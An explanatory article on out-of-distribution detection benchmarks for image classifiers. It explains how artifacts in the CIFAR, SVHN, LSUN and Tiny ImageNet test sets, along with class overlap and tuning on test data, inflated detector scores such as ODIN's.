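# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks: the limits of CIFAR, SVHN and LSUN and the move to ImageNet

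## What do the small-image benchmarks measure, and how?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a machine-learning model receives a kind of input it was not trained on. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks trained on labelled examples to assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. These networks have no "none of these" option, so a classifier whose classes are all animals and vehicles will label a photograph of an apple as an animal or a vehicle, sometimes with high confidence. A detector adds this option by scoring how much each image looks like members of the known classes, and the user rejects images that score below some threshold.

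To compare detectors, researchers need a set of known images, a set of unknown images and a way to count mistakes. For years, they usually used 32×32-pixel images. The known images came from the CIFAR datasets, and the unknown ones were pictures such as house-number digits and shrunken scene photographs.

### Known and unknown images

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 learns ten classes, all of them animals or vehicles. For this classifier, an in-distribution (ID) image, such as a photograph of a dog, belongs to one of those classes, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) image belongs to none of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives apples and mountains as examples of OOD images.

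Images can differ from the training set in two ways. A semantic shift changes what the picture shows, such as from dogs to apples. A covariate shift changes how the picture looks but not its class. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which counts as in-distribution (ID) because it is still a dog, and the classifier should still label it as one.

This definition by class is tidier than the field's original one. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) assumed that training images come from one probability distribution and other images from a second, and that the detector must work out which of the two produced a given image. Under that definition, a blurry photo of a dog could well be OOD even if dogs were a training class. In *OpenOOD*, a shared codebase for running dozens of detectors under the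 same conditions, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued that in image classification "distribution" should refer to the labels, so that OOD images are those whose labels do not occur in the training data.

The disagreement matters because the standard tests take their known images from one dataset and their unknown images from another. The two datasets differ in what they depict, but also in where the images came from and how they were cropped, shrunk and compressed. A good result therefore shows that a detector can tell dataset A from dataset B, but not whether it does so by what the images depict.

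### The baseline score

A classifier with N classes ends in N raw numbers, one per class, called logits. Write them $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$ for an image $x$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$S_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x))}$$

The class with the largest $S_i$ is the classifier's answer, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

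$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i S_i(x)$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and produces logits of 5, 2 and 1. The softmax values are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.94. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, the classifier still predicts the first class, but the MSP is only 0.51.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detector. It is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it can be computed from a trained classifier without retraining. They did not consider the MSP a trustworthy measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it assigned 91% probability to a digit. But the MSP can still work as a detector if OOD images score lower than ID images, and mostly they did. Scene photographs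 got an average MSP of 72% from a CIFAR-10 classifier, but the CIFAR-10 test images scored higher often enough for the MSP to separate the two sets well.

### Counting the mistakes

The literature mainly uses two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which anything above 90% is excellent and anything below 60% is a fail. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

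A small invented example shows how both work. Twenty ID images get these scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.60, 0.45

Ten OOD images get these:

0.89, 0.74, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52, 0.48, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33, 0.28

Accepting 95% of the twenty ID images means accepting nineteen, so the threshold is 0.60 and the detector rejects only the ID image that scored 0.45. Three of the ten OOD images (0.89, 0.74 and 0.65) also score above 0.60, so the FPR95 is 30%.

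AUROC compares every ID image with every OOD image, which makes 200 pairs. The OOD image at 0.89 scores lower than ten ID images, the one at 0.74 lower than sixteen, and the one at 0.65 lower than eighteen. The next three each score lower than nineteen, and the last four score lower than all twenty. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 181 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 90.5%.

If the ID image at 0.60 scored 0.50 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.50 to keep nineteen ID images. Two more OOD images would then pass, raising FPR95 from 30% to 50%, while AUROC would fall only from 90.5% to 89.5%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID images that are hardest for the classifier, whereas AUROC averages over all the images, so two detectors can score nearly the same on one measure and very differently on the other.

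Papers also differ in which class they treat as "positive", which affects FPR95 but not AUROC. Liang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use ID images as the positive class, whereas Zhang and colleagues use OOD images. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the original example, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD images means catching all ten, so the detector must reject every image scoring 0.89 or below, including half of the ID images. The same thirty scores then give an FPR95 of 50% instead of 30%.

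### The datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 nearly always serve as the known data. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but has 100 classes, such as orchids, wardrobes and streetcars, with 600 images in each.

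Researchers also use each CIFAR set as the unknown data for the other, which can make the distinction between known and unknown classes rather fine. The "truck" class of CIFAR-10 covers only big trucks, and Krizhevsky notes that neither it nor "automobile" includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 should therefore accept an image of a big truck and reject one of a pickup.

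SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits from house-number signs. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) cropped the digits from Google Street View photographs and resized each to 32×32 pixels. The dataset has ten classes, one per digit, with 73,257 digits for training and 26,032 for testing.

LSUN (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015) is far larger, with around a million labelled images for each of 10 scene categories and 20 object categories. It includes only images whose shorter side exceeds 256 pixels. OOD tests use only the 10,000 test images from the scene categories, which must be made much smaller before a CIFAR classifier can take them.

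The iSUN images are also scenes, a subset of the SUN database, which covers 397 types of scene. They come from *TurkerGaze* (2015), which used webcams to record where online workers looked in natural scene photographs. OOD detection benchmarks use the 8,925 pictures, shrunk to 32×32, but not the eye-movement data.

Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs. Its images are 64×64 pixels and cover 200 classes, mostly everyday objects and animals. The test set has 10,000 images. They are closer in content to CIFAR's images than pictures of digits or scenes are.

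Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of place, and its test portion in OpenOOD has about 36,500 images. As with the other scene sets, the images must be shrunk to 32×32 pixels for a CIFAR test.

*Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced Textures, also known as DTD, a set of 5,640 web images labeled with 47 English adjectives. A texture fills the frame in each image, so the dataset has almost no scenes or whole objects. These images also have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size.

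Zhang and colleagues sort the unknown sets for CIFAR into two groups by content. Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR set are near-OOD, or hard, because they show objects much as the known data do. SVHN, Textures, Places365 and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far-OOD, or easy. They differ from CIFAR in both meaning and low-level image statistics.

### From Hendrycks and Gimpel to ODIN

The protocol of using one dataset as the "unknown" for another goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. They trained a wide residual network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested how well the MSP detected SUN scenes and random noise. On SUN, the AUROC was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100. The study also covered text and speech. In one text experiment, they left five of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts out of training and tested how well the detector spotted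 posts on those topics. The AUROC was 75%. Unknowns from within a single dataset were therefore much harder to detect than scene photographs were for CIFAR, although text and image results are not directly comparable.

Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that "tethering the evaluations to the exact architectures and datasets in this paper is needless". They advised researchers to choose a variety of datasets and compare against the MSP on their own classifiers.

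Liang and colleagues kept the general setting but changed the out-of-distribution data. They made two test sets from Tiny ImageNet, one by cropping a random 32×32 patch from each image and the other by resizing the whole image to 32×32. They did the same with LSUN, then added resized iSUN images and two kinds of noise. Many later papers reused these cropped and resized sets.

Their detector, ODIN, divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax, and shifts each pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top softmax probability. The score is the maximum softmax probability of the shifted image, again at temperature T. The shift helps because, in their measurements, small pixel changes tend to affect the top probability more on ID images than on OOD ones, so the same shift raises ID scores more.

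The result that made ODIN's name is the first row below. All figures are FPR95 in per cent, from Liang and colleagues.

| Network | Known classes | Unknown images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 3.8 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 69.4 | 17.6 |
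| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 83.3 | 44.0 |
| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 72.9 | 22.7 |
| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |

The drop from 34.7% to 4.3% was a remarkable gain in 2017 for a method that leaves the network unchanged, but it was close to the best case. On a Wide ResNet, the same test gave 23.4%. Liang and colleagues also tuned T and ε separately for each unknown dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it, which nobody could do with truly unknown images. They reported that the choice of tuning set didn't seem to matter much.

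The two LSUN rows for CIFAR-100 use the same photographs, but ODIN wrongly accepts 44.0% of the shrunken ones as in-distribution and only 17.6% of the crops. A 32×32 patch covers at most a sixty-fourth of an LSUN picture, so many crops presumably show a bit of wall or sky and no recognizable object. Liang and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that crops hold only local detail, while shrunken pictures keep their overall layout and so resemble CIFAR images more. Shrinking also leaves traces of its own, which critics later pointed out. Image preparation can therefore change the result as much as a new detector does.

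The last two rows seem to me the most telling, though they got far less attention than the first. In these tests, the network learned 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the other 20 served as the unknown. The known and unknown images share a source, size and style and differ only in class. ODIN's gain was 50 points on cropped Tiny ImageNet but only three points here. Liang and colleagues wrote that they expected detection to become extremely hard in this setting, but they put the results in an appendix.

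Other researchers built on the setup within months. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) tested a new way of training classifiers by running ODIN on them, and reported the results in the same form, separately for each pair of known and unknown datasets.

Small-image benchmarks are widely used largely because they are convenient. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, and that Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by repurposing existing datasets. These datasets are free, including CIFAR-10, a download of about 160 megabytes, and SVHN, which Netzer and colleagues put online. Training on CIFAR also takes far less compute than training on ImageNet, which has 24 times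 as many training images. At the common input size of 224×224, each ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, so a single pass through the training set processes nearly 1,200 times as much data. A laboratory with one graphics card could train a CIFAR classifier, test a new score on half a dozen out-of-distribution datasets and compare its results with everyone else's.

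## Why are SVHN and LSUN images easy to tell from CIFAR images?

The SVHN and LSUN test images show house numbers and scenes, which belong to none of the CIFAR classes, but they also differ from CIFAR images in roughness, contrast and file size. A short calculation on the pixels can detect these differences without any classifier. A detector can therefore do well on SVHN or LSUN and still be poor at telling known classes from unknown ones.

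### What shrinking does to a photograph

LSUN photographs come with the shorter side scaled to 256 pixels. When a program reduces that side to 32 pixels, each pixel of the small image covers an 8×8 block of the larger one. A careful program averages the pixels in each block, which smooths the picture and blends detail finer than the block, such as the slats of a window blind, into an even tone.

A cruder program keeps only one pixel from each block of 64. This turns fine detail into a coarser pattern that was never in the scene, an effect known as aliasing.

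Suppose a row of pixels crosses a window blind that is bright (200) for three pixels, dark (50) for the next three, and so on. Taking every eighth pixel gives 200, 200, 50, 200, 200, 50. Averaging each run of eight pixels gives roughly 144, 125, 106, 144, 125, 106. Neighbouring values differ by as much as 150 with sampling, but by at most 38 with averaging. Sampling also turns a straight slanted edge into a staircase without intermediate tones, because each sampled pixel falls on one side of the edge or the other. Over a whole picture, these sudden jumps between neighbouring pixels (high-frequency patterns, in signal processing) look like noise.

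In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found artificial noise in the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets that Liang and colleagues had released for testing ODIN. They blamed a faulty resizing operation but did not say which step had gone wrong. Shrinking images without smoothing them first would produce this kind of noise.

### A detector without a network

To find out whether the noise alone could give the images away, Tack and colleagues built a detector that uses no neural network. It first measures an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

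$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all neighbouring pairs. In the blind example, one repeat of the pattern adds 45,000 to this sum if the program samples single pixels and only about 2,100 if it averages. The detector then compares the image with the average over the $M$ training images:

$$s(x) = \left|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

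A high value means the image is much rougher or smoother than a normal CIFAR-10 image, and the detector treats it as unknown.

They also made corrected test sets with a standard resizing function from the PyTorch library. For LSUN, they drew 1,000 images from each of the ten scene categories. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 images from a 30-class subset, after dropping four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as "airliner" and "ambulance".

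The table gives AUROC in per cent from Tack and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The MSP comes from a classifier trained on the labels. The last two detectors use no labels. One trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated and treats images whose rotation it predicts badly as unknown. The other, Tack and colleagues' own method CSI, trains a network to tell each image from all others and from rotated copies of itself.

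| Unknown images | Smoothness score | MSP | Rotation prediction | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized set | 95.7 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 97.5 |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 90.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, original resized set | 90.5 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 93.3 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 79.0 | 89.2 |

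The smoothness score beat the MSP of a trained classifier by five points on the original resized LSUN set, but did slightly worse than guessing on the corrected set. In 2018, a researcher who tested the score only on the resized sets could have published it as a new detector and claimed an advance.

The real detectors lost much less. On LSUN, rotation prediction fell by 11.5 points, CSI by about seven and the MSP by only three. On ImageNet, the MSP fell by less than one point, so it seems to have relied little on the noise, though the noise was available as a cue. The four label-free methods that Tack and colleagues tested rank the same on the corrected sets as on the originals, and CSI's lead over the runner-up on LSUN grew from 4.7 points to 8.7. But some of these methods fell behind the MSP. Rotation prediction beat it by about two points on the original Tiny ImageNet set and trailed it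 by about four on the corrected ImageNet set. A variant that also predicts how far an image has been shifted went from two points ahead of the MSP to six behind on LSUN. The artifacts therefore inflated the scores and could also change which of two detectors looked better.

The before-and-after comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the correction, because the corrected sets contain newly sampled photographs. This matters little for LSUN, where the ten scene categories stayed the same. For ImageNet, the classes also changed, so part of the drop may come from harder images. The change in images is a less likely explanation for the collapse of the smoothness score, which happened on both sets.

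Zhang and colleagues exclude both original resized sets from OpenOOD v1.5 because, they say, the artifacts make detection trivial. Earlier results on those sets remain in the literature, including ODIN's 3.8% FPR95 on resized LSUN.

A year before CSI, Ahmed and Courville (2019) ran a similar check in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, but did not trace the problem to resizing. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussian curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and treated images with improbable pixel values as unknown. They measured success by average precision, which is calculated by ranking all images from most to least suspicious. For each unknown image, one finds the share of unknown images among those ranked up to and including it, then averages these shares. If three unknown images rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision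 is 60%. A random order scores about the same as the share of unknown images in the test, or roughly 50% when the known and unknown sets are similar in size.

The pixel model reached 99.8% on resized LSUN, 99.2% on resized iSUN and 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet. It treats each pixel separately, so it can't be detecting jagged edges, and contrast is a more likely cue. In the blind example, the sampled row runs from 50 to 200 and the averaged row only from 106 to 144, so an unsmoothed image keeps more very bright and very dark pixels. But the model also reached 96.8% on cropped Tiny ImageNet, where the last step was cutting out a patch rather than shrinking the picture, so bad resizing is not the only thing that makes these sets easy to detect.

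### Why generative models prefer house numbers

SVHN doesn't need this repair, because its digits came from small crops to begin with. Researchers found its weakness as a test through a puzzle about generative models. These networks learn from unlabelled images to assign any image a likelihood, which is strictly a probability density but is roughly how probable the image would be as another member of the training set. An obvious way to use them for detection is to reject any image with a low likelihood.

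Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a generative model that computes likelihoods exactly. They reported them in bits per dimension,

$$b(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for a 32×32 colour picture. A lower number means a more likely image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow gave new CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.464 bits and SVHN images 2.389. The gap of 1.075 looks small, but over 3,072 values it adds up to 3,300 bits, which means that the model rated a typical house number as likelier than a typical CIFAR photograph by a factor of about $2^{3300}$.

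Nalisnick and colleagues got the same ordering from two other families of generative model, from an average over five separately trained copies of Glow, and at every stage of training. But Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation concerns the spread of pixel values. If a bell curve fitted to training data has mean 0 and variance 1, new data with the same mean but a variance of only 0.25 will cluster around its peak, and so get a higher density on average than the training data. Similarly, they say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 because the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less around the average.

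For a simplified version of Glow, they could show this with algebra. If the two datasets have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, added up over all pixels. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the bell curve onto which the model maps its images. Squares can't be negative, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the network has learned. The derivation is crude, but it led to the correct prediction that moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, would raise the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

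In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) offered a broader explanation. They argued that these models give high likelihoods to simple images, whatever the images show. They measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, such as PNG's. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 across a dozen datasets. In a controlled test, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step.

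Serrà and colleagues then used file size itself as a detector, treating larger files as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The table gives their AUROC, in per cent, for telling each set from CIFAR-10. For the last column, they subtracted the compressed size, also in bits per dimension, from $b(x)$, which leaves the extra bits the trained model uses compared with a general-purpose compressor.

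| Unknown images | Glow likelihood | File size alone | Likelihood corrected for file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | 2.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 54.8 | 71.6 |

An AUROC of 8.3% is far worse than guessing because the detector separates the two sets well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the file-size rule, so that small files count as suspicious, raises its AUROC on SVHN from 7.7% to 92.3%. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, the MSP of a trained classifier reached 88.6% on the same pair of datasets.

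The flipped rule is useless as a general detector because it requires knowing beforehand that the unknown images are simpler than the known ones. It would also accept random noise, which compresses very badly. The smoothness score doesn't require this knowledge, since it flags departures in either direction, and it still reached 85.9% on SVHN.

The corrected score is a more serious proposal, but it also has limits. On SVHN, it ranges from 78.7% to 97.4% depending on the compression format used to measure file size. On CIFAR-100, it reached 73.6% with the generative model Glow but only 53.5% with another, PixelCNN++.

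Researchers still disagree about the cause. In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that the most likely images under a model need not resemble the ones it usually produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely run of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical run has around 600 heads, and all heads would be suspicious. On this view, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model, and proposes another correction for it.

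This disagreement hardly matters for the benchmark, because pixel variance, compressed size and unusual likelihood have nothing to do with whether a picture shows a digit or a dog. SVHN differs so much from CIFAR-10 in these respects that they are enough to separate the two sets almost completely, or to rank them in the wrong order. This doesn't prove that any particular classifier-based detector relies on such cues, but a high score on SVHN can't rule it out. CIFAR-100 is a better test in this regard because smoothness and file size both distinguish it from CIFAR-10 at only about chance level.

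### Holding out classes from one dataset

Ahmed and Courville drew the more radical conclusion that researchers should stop using one dataset as the out-of-distribution examples for another. They argued that a user would want an object classifier to keep working when a new camera or compression setting changes how an image looks, and to raise an alarm when the object itself is new. A test that pairs two datasets can reward detectors for reacting to differences they should ignore. The smoothness score is an extreme case, because it would probably flag a photograph of a dog that had been through the faulty resizing program, even though "dog" is a known class.

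What counts as new also depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognizes objects should recognize the bed.

Their examples of real use all involve finer distinctions than telling a CIFAR frog from an SVHN house number. A nature app, for example, may have to distinguish an undescribed species from known ones, and a diagnostic tool may have to distinguish an unfamiliar disease from familiar ones.

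They therefore recommended holding out classes, as Liang and colleagues had done once with CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten classifiers, each on nine of the ten classes, and tested whether each could detect images of the class left out of its training. They did the same with STL-10, which has ten similar classes, and with five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. They chose average precision over AUROC because anomalies are usually rare, and AUROC does not account for how rare they are. They also used one fixed setting for ODIN throughout, rather than tuning it on the unknown images.

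The results below are average precision in per cent, averaged over all choices of the held-out class, from Ahmed and Courville.

| Dataset or group | Number of classes | Chance | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
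| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

Part of the gap between these numbers and the 99% scores above comes from the measure. With one unknown image in ten, chance is 10% rather than 50%, and even a decent detector can have a modest average precision. The pixel model gives a fairer comparison because it was evaluated on both tests. It scored 99.8% on resized LSUN, where chance is about 50%, but only 11.2% on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, where chance is 10%. The cue it relied on was therefore almost useless on the new test. The MSP remained somewhat effective there, so it must use something beyond raw pixel values.

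The scores behind the CIFAR-10 average also varied widely by held-out class. The MSP reached 49.1% with deer held out but only 14.1% with automobiles held out. The latter is not far above chance, presumably because the classifier confidently mistook cars for trucks. Yet these classifiers labelled about 96% of the known images correctly.

ODIN's advantage over the MSP was under two points on CIFAR-10 and never more than three on the other sets. This fits the small gain in Liang and colleagues' own held-out test. Ahmed and Courville got a larger gain by training the CIFAR-10 classifiers to predict rotations as a second task. The MSP's average rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, and its result with cats held out rose from 38.1% to 53.1%. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned more about object shape. The gains were much smaller on the ImageNet groups.

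Holding out classes doesn't remove every irrelevant cue. Ahmed and Courville point out that people tend to photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector might react to the hand or the track. They therefore hold out each class in turn, because a single split might happen to favour one method.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that splitting a dataset leaves fewer known and unknown classes and so makes the test less like the open world it is meant to represent. They prefer to pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which keeps both sets whole. Both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so they differ little in appearance, although some of their classes overlap. This seems a reasonable compromise for CIFAR, but it depends on having a second labelled set from the same source.

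### Are the easy tests still worth running?

The usual defence of SVHN and LSUN is that a system in use will also receive images very different from its training data. People who use a bird identification app may well send it a screenshot or a photograph of a receipt, and the app should reject those as well as bird species it wasn't trained on. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the detector responds to the content or to unusual pixel statistics, as long as it rejects the image. Ahmed and Courville partly agree, allowing that the old tests may have some value as a very preliminary check or for diagnosing odd behaviour in generative models. OpenOOD v1.5 also keeps SVHN, but reports far-OOD results separately from near-OOD ones.

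On this defence, a good detector must pass the easy test, but passing is weak evidence that it works, because a detector that uses only file size can also pass. Failure is much more informative, and some detectors do fail. On the four far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.7% for the MSP. GradNorm, a later post-hoc detector based on the size of the network's gradients, scored 57.6%, and OpenGAN, which trains a separate network to spot unknown images, scored 54.6%.

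## What other faults do critics find in CIFAR-based evaluation?

Careful resizing removes the noise from the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images, but some of them still show dogs, which are one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

### Known classes in the unknown sets

Six of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes are dog breeds, including Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, and three more are cats. "Dog" and "cat" are CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector is right to accept a Chihuahua, but the usual test counts this as a mistake. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched the unknown sets for such images. They first picked out whole classes that match a known class, then searched the remaining classes for individual images that contain a known object, such as a dog in a bucket.

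| Unknown set | Test images | Showing a CIFAR-10 class | Showing a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

They found no overlap in SVHN, in Textures or between the two CIFAR sets, though CIFAR-100's pickup trucks are similar to CIFAR-10's trucks. Almost no LSUN images show CIFAR-10 classes, but a quarter show CIFAR-100 classes, presumably because CIFAR-100 includes beds, chairs and tables, which are common in LSUN's bedrooms and dining rooms.

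Overlap limits how well a detector can score if it relies only on image content. Such a detector would accept about 95% of Tiny ImageNet's dogs at the usual threshold, as it would any other dogs. Even if it rejected every truly unknown image, its FPR95 for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet would be about 11.5%, and its AUROC about 94%. When Yang and colleagues ran the published ODIN model on the standard test, it got an FPR95 of 0.46% and an AUROC of 99.8%. These scores are better than content alone would allow, so ODIN must have been rejecting Tiny ImageNet's dogs and cats along with everything else.

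This is correct under the field's original definition, because the dogs come from a different source. Yang and colleagues reply that telling CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs is an impractical goal, and that a detector trained to do it would have little use outside the benchmark. They therefore moved the overlapping images to the known side of the test, where the detector should accept them. They also replaced the crude resizing with a smoother method, and used Tiny ImageNet's validation images instead of its test images because the validation images have labels.

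They measured FPR95 after each change, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The energy score in the table below is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree on a set of outlier images. UDG, their own method, groups unlabelled images during training and tries to separate known images from unknown ones.

| Detector | Original test | Validation images | Smoother resizing | Overlap moved to known side |
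|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 14.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Energy score | 1.56 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| MCD | 0.01 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| UDG | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

Resizing accounts for 36 of ODIN's 55 points, while fixing the labels, the change the paper is named after, accounts for only about five. MCD lost nearly everything when the pictures changed from test to validation images of the same dataset, which suggests that it had been fitted to particular files or that the two sets differ in some other way. ODIN's AUROC hardly changed in the last step, from 88.3% to 88.8%. The relocated dogs and cats probably score lower than CIFAR's own, so the threshold must drop to accept 95% of the enlarged known set, and more unknown images are then accepted too.

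For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues chose the simpler fix of deleting the images that overlapped with CIFAR-10, 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. This removes the unfair penalty, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a detector would accept a dog from another source. Zhang and colleagues describe the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 as the same and give no separate count, although Yang and colleagues had found about twice as many overlapping Places365 images for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. Other papers, including *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), kept the re-sorted version. Label overlap came up again with the ImageNet test sets.

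### Tuning on the test

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on the same unknown dataset that they then tested it on, and the Mahalanobis detector, which appeared soon after, had a similar problem. This detector takes a network's features, the vector of numbers computed just before the logits, and measures how far they are from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features usually vary together. The original version combined such distances from several layers, and its designers used out-of-distribution samples to choose each layer's weight.

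Tuning of this kind gives the detector a look at the exam. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little tried to measure how much it helps in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018). Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets instead of two:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector needs, on the known data.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings with one unknown dataset.
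3. Test it on a different unknown dataset.

A researcher might train on CIFAR-10, choose the threshold with handwritten digits and test on CIFAR-100. Shafaei and colleagues repeated this over 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary pairs. They used equal numbers of known and unknown images and measured plain accuracy, so random guessing would score 50%.

An ordinary neural network trained to tell the known dataset from the unknown one was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third. This is an extreme case, because the network could adjust all its weights to the unknown images. Shafaei and colleagues found that the two-dataset test overrates a detector more when the detector has more freedom to fit the unknown data. ODIN has only two settings and a threshold, so it can't fit that data as closely. It was the best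 detector on larger images, though its average accuracy there stayed below 80%.

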